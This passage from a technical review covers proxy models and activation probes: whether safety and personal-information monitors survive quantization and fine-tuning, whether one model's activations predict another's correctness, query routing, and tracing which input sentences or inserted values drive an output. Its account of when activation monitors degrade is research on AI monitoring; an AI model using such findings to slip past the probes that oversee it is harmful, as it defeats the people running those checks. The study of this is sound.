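A probe can also stop working when a company modifies its model without replacing it. *Quantization* stores the model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. *Fine-tuning* continues training on new examples. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources by training only small matrices added to the existing weights, and QLoRA does the same on a quantized model.

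In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then applied them unchanged to updated versions of the same models. The tests covered four detection tasks, six layers and up to 12 updates per model.

| Update | Probes that lost at least 0.05 of AUROC | Probes that fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization, five methods | 1.9% | 0% |
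| LoRA | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Probes for personal information in a prompt were the most fragile. Across all updates, 57.1% of them lost at least 0.05, compared with 7.9% of the probes that detect unsafe prompts in XSTest. Quantization caused only 16 of the 768 large drops, so at least four in five personal-information probes must have had a large drop after fine-tuning. Their median recall at a 5% false-alarm rate fell by 13.8 points. Duan suggests that models represent personal information in low-variance directions that fine-tuning easily shifts. Some of the fine-tuning also trained the models to remove personal information, which may have contributed to these losses.

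The information the probe relied on was usually still present in the updated model. In a sample of 42 cases, retraining the probe on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost accuracy. Labels were often unnecessary. Duan transferred a probe between two versions of one model by running the same unlabelled prompts through both, fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applying the old probe to the result.

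The map repaired all 111 probes that needed it, but Duan's criterion for repair was lenient, since a probe passed if it regained half of its loss or rose above 0.70. The averages are stronger evidence, as personal-information probes averaged between 0.853 and 0.861 after the repair, compared with 0.855 before the update.

Duan could also partly predict which probes would degrade, using only information available before the update. For types of update not used to fit the predictor, predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best simple average of earlier results. For a model not used to fit it, the improvement was only 0.03. Such predictions can help an operator decide which probes to recheck first, but they can't replace rechecking.

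Bakker and Louizos found larger drops on XSTest than Duan did. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on 256 or 512 examples, half of them refusals, and ordinary probes lost between 0.05 and 0.10 of AUROC. Probes that read angles to anchors across six layers lost at most 0.042 on the 3B model and 0.012 on the 7B model. This benefit may come from combining layers rather than from the anchors, because anchored probes that read one layer of the 7B model lost more than ordinary probes in every test. The experiment did not include an ordinary probe on the same six layers combined, which would help to settle this.

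A company may replace its model more than once. Alpman and Altun moved probes from one model to a second and then to a third, with separate anchors for each step. Across five tasks, the median chain kept between 95.7% and 99.9% of direct transfer's advantage, but the worst chain kept only 47%. An operator could not detect such a failure from the unlabelled anchors, and would still need some labelled prompts to check the probe after each replacement.

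## Can one model's activations predict whether another will answer correctly?

A proxy can often predict whether a larger model will answer a question correctly, mainly because the two models tend to find the same questions hard. This is proxy reading with a correctness label, so the probe reads the proxy's activations and learns from the target's graded answers. (The transferred mathematics probes in the previous section read the target's own activations instead.)

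### Early results with weaker models

Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, took answers from GPT-4 and estimated confidence in them with Llama 2 70B, an open model. At the time, GPT-4 and Claude-v1.3 did not give users the probabilities of their answers. Users could ask GPT-4 to state its confidence, but it answered 0.9 about half the time, so its stated confidence did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. The substitute was the probability Llama 2 gave to its own answer, even if GPT-4 had chosen a different one. The method used output probabilities, not activations, and needed no trained probe.

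The study's main measure is the average of GPT-4's accuracy on its most confident 1% of answers, its most confident 2%, and so on up to 100%. Random confidence scores would give 73.5%, GPT-4's ordinary accuracy on the 12 question sets. GPT-4's stated confidence gave 80.5%, Llama 2's probabilities 82.1%, and a weighted mix of the two 83.4%. AUROC barely differed between the first two, at about 0.65 for stated confidence and 0.657 for Llama 2's probabilities. The same probabilities had an AUROC of 0.738 for Llama 2's own answers.

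Shrivastava and colleagues also noticed that a stand-in works better when it and the target get the same questions right. The correlation between the stand-in's correct answers and GPT-4's was 0.39 for Llama 2 70B and 0.19 for Llama 2 13B.

In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) used a smaller model's activations to predict whether a larger model would be confident about the next token of a text. A model that knows the fact will be confident about how to continue "Vänern is the largest lake in", because there is essentially one right continuation, but even a very knowledgeable model will be unsure how to continue "Vänern is", because there are many.

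A linear probe on LLaMA 7B's activations predicted whether LLaMA 65B was nearly certain of the next token or about as unsure as the 7B model. The test used only tokens for which the 7B model was unsure, with an entropy (a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens) between 2 and 3 bits. On new Wikipedia articles, the probe's AUROC was 0.93, compared with 0.54 for the 7B model's entropy alone. The same probe scored 0.79 on code and 0.88 on posts from question-and-answer forums.

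This test was easier than a real application because it left out tokens for which the large model was moderately confident. Including them lowered accuracy from 85% to about 75%. The labels also measured the large model's confidence, which can be high even when its answer is wrong. The probe probably detects, in part, whether the text allows only one continuation, which is a property of the input.

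### Self-probes and probes on other models

Ashuach and colleagues tested whether a model's own activations predict if it will answer correctly better than another model's activations do. Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B answered questions from three factual datasets (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two mathematical ones (MATH and GSM1K). Each dataset had 1,000 to 10,000 questions.

For each target, the researchers trained linear probes on activations at the last token of the question. The activations came from the target itself, from one of the other two models, or from an embedding model, which turns a text into a single vector for search and comparison. The researchers tested every fifth layer and averaged the AUROCs.

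On the full datasets, self-probes had no general advantage. In mathematics, *external probes*, which read another model's activations, did just as well, and so did probes on the embedding model. On factual questions, the self-probes for Llama and Qwen did no better than the best external probe. Gemma's self-probe was ahead by about 0.02, but Gemma's activations were usually also the best external source for the other models, so Gemma may simply encode questions in more useful detail.

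These results could mean that a model's activations contain no private information about whether it will succeed, only public information that any model can extract from the question. Alternatively, private information may exist, but the proxy's own private information makes up for the lack of the target's.

### The agreement confound

A proxy's private information can replace the target's when the two models usually get the same questions right and the same questions wrong. For example, two models might each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and be either both right or both wrong on 80 of the 100.

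| | Target right | Target wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy right | 50 | 10 |
| Proxy wrong | 10 | 30 |

Suppose a detector could identify perfectly which questions the proxy gets right, but had no other information. If we used it to predict the target's results, it would be correct on 80 of the 100 questions, with an AUROC of 0.79, but wrong on all 20 questions where the models disagree.

The models in Ashuach and colleagues' experiment agreed on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so an external probe's good performance is weak evidence that the proxy's activations contain anything specific to the target. The researchers removed this agreement confound by testing the probes only on the *disagreement subset*, the questions that only one model answered correctly.

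They still trained the probes on all the questions. On the disagreement subset, the target is right exactly when the proxy is wrong, so a probe trained only there could learn to detect the proxy's failures and predict the opposite for the target.

### Questions on which the models disagree

On these questions, the self-probe beat the best external probe in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, by about 5%. This figure is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the self-probe closes:

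(self-probe AUROC − external AUROC) / (1 − external AUROC)

The differences in AUROC are smaller. The table shows the self-probe's AUROC minus the best external probe's, from a version of the experiment that added Qwen3-32B.

| Target | TriviaQA, all questions | TriviaQA, disagreements | HotpotQA, all questions | HotpotQA, disagreements | MATH, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.021 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
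| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.012 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.007 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.006 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

Self-probes also predict these cases poorly. Gemma's gain of 0.034 on TriviaQA closed 6.8% of the distance between the external probe's AUROC and a perfect 1.0, which implies an AUROC of about 0.50 for the external probe and 0.53 for the self-probe. The same calculation puts the self-probes for factual disagreements between roughly 0.49 and 0.57. Choosing the best layer instead of averaging across layers raises the range to about 0.53 to 0.61. On all TriviaQA questions, Gemma's self-probe reached about 0.75. So a self-probe mostly predicts whether a question is hard for models in general.

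The disagreement subset also puts external probes at a disadvantage. In the example of 100 questions, the detector with perfect knowledge of the proxy has an AUROC of 0 on the disagreements, while random guessing has 0.5. An external probe that relies on the proxy's private information errs in the same way, so a self-probe can outperform it without using much private information of its own. Ashuach and colleagues address a different objection, that disagreements are harder to predict, by noting that this should hurt both kinds of probe equally. The factual result is still evidence that models hold private information, since the proxy must have some to mislead its probe. But the 5% may overstate how much a self-probe gains from the target's private information.

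In mathematics, self-probes had no advantage even on questions where the models disagreed. On GSM1K, external probes for the three smaller targets scored 0.09 to 0.145 higher than self-probes at the best layer, though each pair of these models disagreed on only 142 to 216 questions.

On factual questions, the self-probe's advantage on disagreements was close to zero in the early layers, became reliable about 25–40% of the way through the model, and then grew. On MATH, it stayed near zero at every layer. Ashuach and colleagues link the pattern on factual questions to the retrieval of facts from memory, which builds up across layers and differs between models.

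A plausible reason is that recalling a fact depends on what a particular model learned, while the difficulty of a mathematical problem depends more on its structure, which any competent model can represent. But much of the factual signal is also in the question's words, which any model can read. When the researchers reduced each question to its names and nouns, probes on the factual datasets kept 54–75% of their advantage over guessing. Probes kept 76% on MATH, probably because words such as "eigenvalue" indicate a difficult topic, but fell to chance on GSM1K, a set of school-level word problems.

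Qwen3-32B is about four times larger than the other models, so it is the closest this study comes to testing a real size gap. Across all questions, the best smaller model's activations predicted the 32B model's correctness slightly better than its own did, by 0.006 to 0.014 on factual questions and 0.020 on GSM1K. On questions where the models disagreed, the probe trained on the 32B model's own activations did better on TriviaQA and HotpotQA but not on Mintaka. The larger model's private information was therefore no more useful than that of the smaller models, but a fourfold difference is weak evidence about a target a hundred times larger than its proxy.

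### How much do activations add to the text?

If most of the useful information is public, a classifier that reads only the text might do nearly as well as a probe. Studies of single models disagree about this, partly because they compare probes with very different text classifiers.

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) compared self-probes with four simple baselines that used features such as the question's words, length, subject and expected difficulty. On a new set of 784 questions, Qwen3-1.7B's activations added at most about 3 percentage points of accuracy to the best baseline, which was within the noise. On balanced samples from the established datasets PopQA and TriviaQA, Llama 3.2 3B's activations added 21 to 25 points, which was 2.2 to 5.7 times the gain for Qwen3-1.7B on the same datasets.

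Size doesn't explain the difference, because moving from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B changed the margin by less than 2 points. Kazei notes that Llama 3 was trained to refuse questions it had answered confidently but wrongly, and that the reports on the other models describe nothing similar. If this training caused the difference, how well activations predict correctness depends on a model's training as well as its size.

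In Ashuach and colleagues' experiment, a probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a larger relative, predicted that model's correctness no better than a probe on another model did when tested on all TriviaQA questions. A gain of 21 points over simple text features therefore does not mean that the information is private to the model being predicted. Activations from any good language model probably capture a question's difficulty better than a list of its words does.

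Once the model has written an answer, a text classifier can use that too. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) measured what a model's activations add to error detection beyond nearly everything else an operator could record: the prompt, the answer, token probabilities and the consistency of repeated answers. They tested two models on cybersecurity questions. In the recall task, the models had to give the official identifiers of attack techniques or software weaknesses, and an answer counted as an error if the identifier did not exist.

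| Model and task | Activations alone | Everything else | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, recall | 0.944 | 0.989 | 0.991 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recall | 0.915 | 0.971 | 0.975 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.829 | 0.820 | 0.849 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.792 | 0.747 | 0.806 |

In the recall task, a probe on activations performs very well by itself but adds almost nothing to the identifiers. The identifiers alone gave an AUROC of 0.983 for Qwen, which left little room for improvement. Activations helped more in multiple choice, although part of Llama's gain came from an incomplete baseline. Llama usually explained its choice, and the gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039 when Li, Ma and Wang included the full explanation in the baseline.

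*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a test on the first 48 tokens of responses that had not yet stated an answer. The model's own activations predicted eventual correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a classifier based on word frequencies in the prompt and those tokens. But a fine-tuned language model that read the visible text, in effect a proxy, did about as well as the activations, so the activations' advantage over text depends on how good the text reader is. The sample had only 45 incorrect answers, too few to reveal small differences between the methods.

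### Predicting success in order to route queries

A *router* chooses which of several models should answer each query, usually to save money without losing accuracy. It has to estimate each model's chance of success before any of them answers. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) estimates this for mathematics and coding with linear probes on each model's own activations. A router that probes a single proxy model instead doesn't have to run every candidate on the prompt, and it can include closed models.

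In *LLM Router*, Varshney, Surla and colleagues (2026) built such a system at NVIDIA. They collected nine models' answers to 14,469 questions from MMLU-Pro (exam questions), LiveCodeBench (programming) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions). They then trained probes on six open models to predict whether each of the nine would answer correctly. The table shows some of the results.

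| Proxy | Target | Probe on proxy, AUROC | Self-probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3.5-122B | 0.883 | 0.886 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.806 | 0.804 |
| Nemotron Nano 30B | Nemotron Super 120B | 0.749 | 0.856 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.856 | 0.804 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.864 | Not possible |
| Qwen3.5-35B | GPT-5.4 | 0.844 | Not possible |

In two of the three same-family pairs, a proxy with about a sixth to a third of the target's parameters matched the self-probe. The Nemotron proxy did much worse, but it also predicted its own correctness poorly, at 0.750, so its activations seem to be poor predictors of any model's correctness. By contrast, Qwen3.5-35B's activations predicted GPT-OSS-120B's correctness better than GPT-OSS-120B's own activations did.

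The choice of proxy mattered more than the choice of target. With GPT-5.4 as the target, the six proxies scored between 0.735 and 0.852, while Qwen3.5-35B as a proxy scored between 0.844 and 0.890 across all nine targets. This pattern would be expected if the probes relied mostly on public information. Activation probes also don't always outperform routers based on text embeddings. The best such router averaged 0.807 across the nine targets, compared with 0.823 for probes on GPT-OSS-20B, 0.869 for Qwen3.5-35B and 0.748 for Nemotron Nano.

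All of these scores are helped by agreement among the nine models, which were all right on 52.5% of the questions and all wrong on 12.8%. The benchmarks also differ greatly in difficulty, so a probe can gain a lot by recognising which one a question comes from. When Varshney and colleagues removed Humanity's Last Exam from the training data and tested their router only on that benchmark, its average AUROC was 0.637, compared with at most 0.554 for the text-based routers. The full router reached 0.882 on the mixed questions. Some of that drop comes from the unfamiliar questions and some from testing on only one benchmark, and the experiment does not separate the two.

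In *Scout Before You Route*, Milios and Pal (2026) worked within one benchmark at a time and with a larger size gap. Their proxy was a version of Qwen3-4B, and the candidates included GPT-OSS-120B, which is 30 times larger. When they used the 4B model's activations as input to an existing router's success predictor, AUROCs ranged from 0.55 to 0.81 across nine benchmarks. A small fine-tuned text encoder gave 0.52 to 0.73. These predictors had only a few hundred training problems per benchmark, which may also help explain why they scored below the NVIDIA router.

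Milios and Pal mainly used the proxy to predict how long each candidate's answer would be, since a model that reasons at length can cost many times more on one problem than on another. Compared with assuming each model's median length, these predictions cut spending by 9–33% at equal accuracy on eight of the nine benchmarks. Answer length suits a proxy well because the same problems tend to draw long answers from different models. In nearly every case, the lengths of other models' answers to the same problem explained most of the variation in the length of a candidate's answer.

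They repeated the experiment with proxies of different sizes, each predicting both success and length. The table gives the spending saved.

| Proxy | LiveCodeBench | Omni-MATH | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 24.1% | 27.9% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 27.6% | 29.0% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 25.5% | 28.1% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.9% | 30.7% | 20.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 28.8% | 27.9% | 20.1% |

Making the proxy larger than about 1.7 billion parameters brought no consistent benefit, and the 14B model's benefit was too small to justify running it. Reading activations did help, since an embedding model with 4 billion parameters predicted success less accurately than the proxy on every benchmark.

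A proxy needs few labels for this purpose. With only 20 labelled problems from a benchmark, the length probes kept 51–81% of their full saving on the five benchmarks tested. But they do not always work on new kinds of question. Milios and Pal trained the whole router on some benchmarks and tested it on another without new labels. On LiveCodeBench it saved 26.0%, compared with 27.8% for a router trained there. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, it made a loss of 3.4%, compared with a saving of 23.5% for a router trained there.

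Correctness probes may also transfer poorly between kinds of questions. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) found that the directions separating correct from incorrect answers on science questions, school biology and TruthfulQA were nearly at right angles to one another in two small models. They labelled whether an answer supplied in the prompt was correct, not whether the model would answer correctly itself, so the evidence is indirect. It still suggests training a proxy's probe on the kinds of questions the target will receive.

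Routing also tests whether a proxy can predict when models will disagree, because choosing between models can raise accuracy only when one is right and another is wrong. In Varshney and colleagues' pool of nine models, a perfect router would have beaten the best single model by 7.2 percentage points. Their router beat it by 1.2 points, and the best text-based router beat it by 1.1. In a second pool of 11 large models, which disagreed on 62% of questions, their router gained 10.9 points out of a possible 23.9, compared with 8.3 for text-based routing.

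Some of that larger gain may come from sending each benchmark's questions to the model that does best on it. Milios and Pal cite a large evaluation in which routers came close to this simple rule. In their own tests, even the most accurate routing policy finished 0.2 to 2.7 points below the best single model on seven of the nine benchmarks. The 4B proxy could identify problems that a cheap model would probably solve, but it could not reliably predict which of two strong models would solve a particular problem.

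## Do a proxy and its target react to the same parts of an input?

Two models can give the same answer because of different parts of a text. So a proxy that predicts a target's answers well may still be poor at identifying which sentence produced them. This matters when an attacker wrote one of the sentences.

### Measuring influence by deletion

The simplest way to measure a sentence's influence is to remove it, run the model again and see how much the answer changes. The size of this change is the sentence's *attribution*. For true-or-false questions, Chlenski and colleagues describe a model's answer by its *log-odds*,

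ℓ = log P(true) − log P(false)

which are positive when the model favours "true" and negative when it favours "false". The attribution of sentence i is then

Δℓ(i) = ℓ(whole prompt) − ℓ(prompt without sentence i)

Suppose a model gives "true" a probability of 0.90 and "false" 0.09 when it sees the whole passage, so ℓ = log 10 ≈ 2.3. Without the second sentence, the probabilities are 0.30 and 0.60, so ℓ = log 0.5 ≈ −0.7, and the second sentence has an attribution of 3.0. Without the third sentence, they are 0.88 and 0.11, so the third sentence has an attribution of 0.2.

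Log-odds are useful because an outsider can compute them for some closed models. A language model gives each token t a score z·u(t), where z is the last layer's activation and u(t) is a fixed vector for that token. It converts the scores to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their total, so

log P(t) = z·u(t) − C

where C is the logarithm of the total over the whole vocabulary. An outsider who sees only a few log-probabilities can't work out C. But C is the same for every token, so it cancels when we subtract one log-probability from another:

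ℓ = z·u(true) − z·u(false) = z·v, where v = u(true) − u(false)

This has the same form as a linear probe's score, but its weights v are part of the model itself. Anyone who can see both answers' log-probabilities can therefore measure a closed model's activation along this one direction.

The method fails when the interface leaves out one of the answers. The closed models in this study returned their 19 most likely tokens, and a model that is nearly certain of "true" may not have "false" among them. Chlenski and colleagues excluded such cases, the ones where the closed model was most confident. This removed about a quarter of the deletions for pairs that included GPT-4.1.

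### Same answers, different evidence

Chlenski and colleagues compared eleven models: four Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, four Llama models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They had access to the internals of five, the largest with 14 billion parameters. They used the other six, including two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, through interfaces that return log-probabilities.

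The main test used BoolQ, a set of 3,270 true-or-false questions, each with a passage. The researchers removed one sentence at a time, including the instructions and the question, for a total of 27,516 deletions. They then measured four kinds of agreement between a proxy and a target, which they call *surrogate fidelity*.

| Kind of fidelity | What it compares | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The two models' log-odds for each prompt | Log-probabilities from both |
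| Attribution | The two models' changes in log-odds for each deletion | Log-probabilities from both |
| Mechanistic | The two models' internal reactions to each deletion, or their attention | Internals of both |
| Cross-level | The proxy's internal signals and the target's attributions | Internals of the proxy, log-probabilities from the target |

Each is an r², the squared correlation between the two sets of numbers. It is 1 if a straight line converts one set into the other and 0 if the two have no linear relationship. The next table gives medians over pairs of models. WinoGrande is a set of sentences, each with a blank to fill from two options.

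| Test | Predictions | Attributions | Attention | Proxy's attention and target's attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, sentences removed | 0.718 | 0.451 | 0.904 | 0.002 |
| BoolQ, single words removed | 0.719 | 0.168 | 0.801 | 0.002 |
| WinoGrande | 0.224 | 0.152 | 0.852 | 0.018 |

On BoolQ, all 55 pairs of models agreed more in their predictions than in their attributions. For pairs of one open and one closed model, median agreement was 0.669 for predictions and 0.404 for attributions.

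Random variation explains almost none of the gap. When Chlenski and colleagues ran GPT-4o repeatedly on the same prompts, its attributions correlated at 0.953 between runs. That much noise would still allow an r² of at least 0.913 for any pair in the study.

Some of the r² of 0.451 does not depend on the passage's content. Removing the question moves almost any model away from the answer it gave, so two models react similarly to that deletion even if they rely on different evidence. To measure this, the researchers shuffled one model's attributions among segments with the same role and position, for prompts on which each model gave the same answer. The shuffled attributions still had an r² of 0.175 with the other model's. For passage sentences alone, r² was 0.017 with shuffling and 0.404 without it, so 0.404 is the better estimate of how far two models depend on the same evidence.

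Agreement was much lower for single words, at 0.168. Noise can't explain this drop either, because the drop was just as large between open models, which give identical results on every run. A proxy is therefore better for identifying which sentence influenced a target than which word did.

Attributions also agree less when the change is to a task's framing. On ANLI, a set of questions about whether one statement follows from another, Chlenski and colleagues replaced the system prompt with ten alternatives and compared how each model's log-odds shifted. The log-odds had an average r² of 0.480 between models, but the shifts had an average of only 0.092. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which come from the same company, the figures were 0.840 and 0.095.

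### What prediction agreement measures

The gap between predictions and attributions comes partly from pooling questions whose answer is "true" with those whose answer is "false". Suppose two models both have log-odds of about 5 on true questions and −5 on false ones, with independent variation around those values (standard deviation 2). Within either group their log-odds are unrelated, but across all questions r² is (25/29)² ≈ 0.74, because both models get the answers right. Attributions are less affected, since subtracting one log-odds from another removes whatever the two have in common.

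Chlenski and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison within each group.

| BoolQ prompts | Predictions | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", and both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", and both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Within a group, most of the gap disappears, and when both models are right it reverses. The last two rows exaggerate the reversal because they include only prompts whose log-odds have the same sign. This narrows the range of log-odds, which tends to lower a correlation. Still, the 0.718 mostly reflects agreement on the answers and is weak evidence about whether two models are confident about the same questions. Agreement confounds correctness probes in a similar way.

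Prediction agreement is still a good way to choose a proxy. Across the 55 pairs, its rank correlation with attribution agreement was 0.94, and it needs only one run per prompt. It would rule out Qwen-0.5B, which agreed poorly with every other model, including the larger Qwens. Qwen-0.5B's log-odds for true and false questions overlapped heavily, so it often could not answer them.

Model family matters less: median attribution agreement was 0.489 within families and 0.439 between them. The highest agreement, 0.826, was between two versions of the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, while Qwen-7B and Qwen-14B reached 0.561.

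### When the proxy finds the right sentence

Averages hide large differences between prompts. Chlenski and colleagues looked more closely at Qwen-14B and GPT-4o, and measured how often the same passage sentence had the largest attribution in both models. They sorted the prompts by what they call *support*, the largest attribution that any one sentence has in favour of the proxy's own answer. Support can be calculated without using the target.

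Qwen and GPT-4o had the same top sentence on 82% of prompts in the third with the highest support, and on 47% of the rest. On the high-support prompts, a randomly chosen sentence would match GPT-4o's top sentence 29% of the time, and the sentence that shares the most words with the question would match it 63% of the time. So part of Qwen's success comes from cases that don't need a language model.

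The result held for all six models that the researchers treated as closed, with 76–86% agreement on high-support prompts and 43–53% on the others. With Llama-3.1-8B as the proxy, agreement was nearly as high, at 70–84% on high-support prompts and 42–48% on the others. Two closed models agreed with each other on 78% of Qwen's high-support prompts, so a large model would not have been a much better proxy on these questions.

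The proxy's confidence can't replace support as a way to predict whether it shares a top sentence with its target. On the third of prompts where Qwen was most confident, it had the same top sentence as the closed models 57% of the time, compared with 61% on the rest. A model can be very confident without depending on any single sentence, for example when it already knows the answer or when several sentences point to the same answer.

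"True" answers also made up 82–86% of the high-support prompts. A passage usually states a true claim in one sentence, but a "false" answer often depends on something the passage leaves out, which deleting text can't reveal. When Qwen answered "false", agreement on high-support prompts was only 53–68%.

The proxy did worst on target errors that it didn't share. When a closed model answered wrongly and Qwen gave the same wrong answer, the two had the same top sentence on 66–80% of high-support prompts. When Qwen answered correctly instead, the figure was 40–49%, no better than on low-support prompts. Someone investigating a target's unexpected mistake would therefore learn little from a proxy that didn't make it.

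### Giving the proxy the target's reply

A proxy can also process the target's reply along with the prompt. *AttriBoT* (2024) removes parts of a long context and measures how much each removal lowers the probability that a small model assigns to a larger model's response. When the two models belonged to the same family, these drops were highly correlated with the larger model's own.

This looks more encouraging than the BoolQ results, probably largely because the answers are of a different kind. A written response often repeats names and phrases from its source, so almost any model can connect the two, whereas the answer "true" has no such overlap with its source.

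Others have used the same idea to save money. *RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) keeps a closed model's output fixed and uses a smaller open model to compute how much each part of the input contributed to it, so it needs far fewer calls to the closed model. *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (2025) applies explanations from cheap models to expensive ones and measures how faithfully they reflect the expensive model's decisions.

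Methods that use the target's reply can only run after the target has written it. They can help with an investigation or check an action before a program carries it out, but they can't screen a prompt in advance.

### Similar attention, different effects

Deletion takes 21 runs for a prompt with 20 sentences, but a model's attention weights are available after one run. Each attention step has several *heads*, and each head gives the earlier tokens weights that add up to 1. These weights control how much information the head takes from each token. Adding up the weights on a sentence seems to show how much the model used it.

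Small and large models have similar attention patterns. Chlenski and colleagues averaged attention weights over all heads and layers and found a median r² of 0.904 between open models. Even Qwen-0.5B, the worst proxy on every other test, had attention similar to that of larger models. But the proxy's average attention explained only 0.2% of the variation in another model's attributions. The researchers call this an *access–validity inversion* because the signals that require access to a model's internals agree best across models but predict a model's behaviour worst.

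The comparison is somewhat unfair to attention because attention is never negative, while an attribution can be positive or negative depending on which answer it favours. When Chlenski and colleagues ignored the sign and predicted only the size of each deletion's effect, attention explained about 20% of the variation. Much of that came from the question, which gets a lot of attention and has a large effect in every model. On passage sentences alone, average attention explained 14%.

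The proxy's activations did better. A sentence's attribution depends on how far its removal moves the last activation and in what direction:

Δℓ = ‖Δz‖ · ‖v‖ · cos(Δz, v)

A proxy's internals predict fairly well how much a sentence matters to a target, but poorly which answer the sentence supports. On passage sentences, the size of the change in the proxy's activation, ‖Δz‖, explained 42.5% of the variation in the size of another model's attributions. Between open models, r² was 0.599 for ‖Δz‖ but only 0.137 for the direction of the change, cos(Δz, v).

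Overall similarity between a proxy and its target does not show whether they react to the same parts of an input. Among ten pairs of open models, those with higher CKA agreed more in their predictions but less in their attributions.

### Tracing inputs with a trained readout of attention

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) had much more success with attention in *Sightline*. They study programs that insert values, such as a customer's message or a retrieved document, into a prompt template and then use the model's output. To detect outputs that could contain private or untrusted material, the program has to identify which inserted values each output depends on. The cautious approach is to assume that it depends on all of them, although 12–14% of the values in the study's test set had no visible effect.

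Sightline runs a model over the recorded prompt and output together. For each attention head, it records the average and maximum attention that the output's tokens give to an inserted value, and the value's share of all attention to the prompt. This gives 3,456 numbers for the 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B. A logistic regression then predicts from these numbers whether the output used the value. This is a probe like those in earlier sections, but it takes attention weights as input instead of activations.

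A trained readout can work where averaging fails because attention shows only where a head reads from. The head may write nothing useful, or another head may cancel what it writes. Xu and colleagues prove this with an example that we can adapt to an email header and a customer's request.

| | Attention to header | Attention to request |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Head 2 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 0.8 | 0.2 |
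| Head 1 minus head 2 | −0.4 | 0.4 |

Suppose that head 2 writes −0.6 times what head 1 would write for the same content. The header then contributes 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 and the request contributes 0.4, so only the request affects the output. Both heads attend more to the header than to the request, so any score that rises with attention wrongly ranks the header higher. A readout that gives head 2 a negative weight can rank the request higher. *Sentinel* (2025), which selects useful sentences from long documents, likewise trains positive and negative weights on individual heads.

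Xu and colleagues tested how much each part of this design matters. They measured accuracy by *Macro-F1*. F1 combines the share of reported cases that are correct with the share of true cases found, and Macro-F1 averages F1 over the values that the output used and those it did not. Averaging the heads within each layer lowered Macro-F1 by 6.6 to 13.7 points out of 100. Forbidding negative weights lowered AUROC from 0.965 to about 0.92. Negative weights therefore help, but most of the accuracy comes from learning which heads to use.

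To test the method on closed models, the researchers treated each of four small open models in turn as if it were closed. The other models processed its prompts and outputs, each using a readout trained only on that model's own outputs. The table gives Macro-F1 scores. Labeling every value as used would score about 47.

| Model whose attention Sightline reads | Output from Qwen3-8B | Output from Granite 4.2 3B | Output from Gemma 4 E2B | Output from Nemotron 3 Nano 4B |
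|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.0 | 84.9 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| Granite 4.2 3B | 85.2 | 84.1 | 84.5 | 83.4 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 85.7 | 85.4 | 86.7 | 84.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 82.4 | 82.1 | 82.5 | 81.1 |

Across the twelve pairs of different models, using another model's attention instead of the target's own changed the score by −4.2 to +3.2 points, with an average of −0.4. With Qwen3-8B as the proxy, the method scored 14.3 to 15.5 points higher than looking for text shared by the value and the output. All three proxies did better on Nemotron's outputs than Nemotron itself did, and only 4 of Nemotron's 42 layers are attention layers.

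The way the labels were made helps explain why a proxy does so well. Three large language models read each prompt and output and judged whether the output visibly reflected the value. Like an input label, this label can be assigned without access to the target's internals, though it depends on the output as well as the prompt. A value that influenced the target without leaving a visible trace would be labelled "not used". BoolQ attributions, by contrast, come from the target's own reactions, which are harder for another model to predict.

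The proxy's attention still provides information that is hard to get by questioning the proxy directly. When the researchers asked Qwen3-8B whether each output reflected each value, it answered yes about 99% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.67. The readout of its attention had an AUROC above 0.93.

Sightline's results also show that deletion can miss a fact the output depends on. If a prompt contains the same fact twice, removing either copy changes nothing. When Xu and colleagues added two extra copies of a value to each prompt, deletion's AUROC fell to between 0.54 and 0.69, while the attention readout's stayed at 0.99 or above. Some disagreement between models on BoolQ could have a similar cause, if one model needs both of two overlapping sentences and another needs only one.

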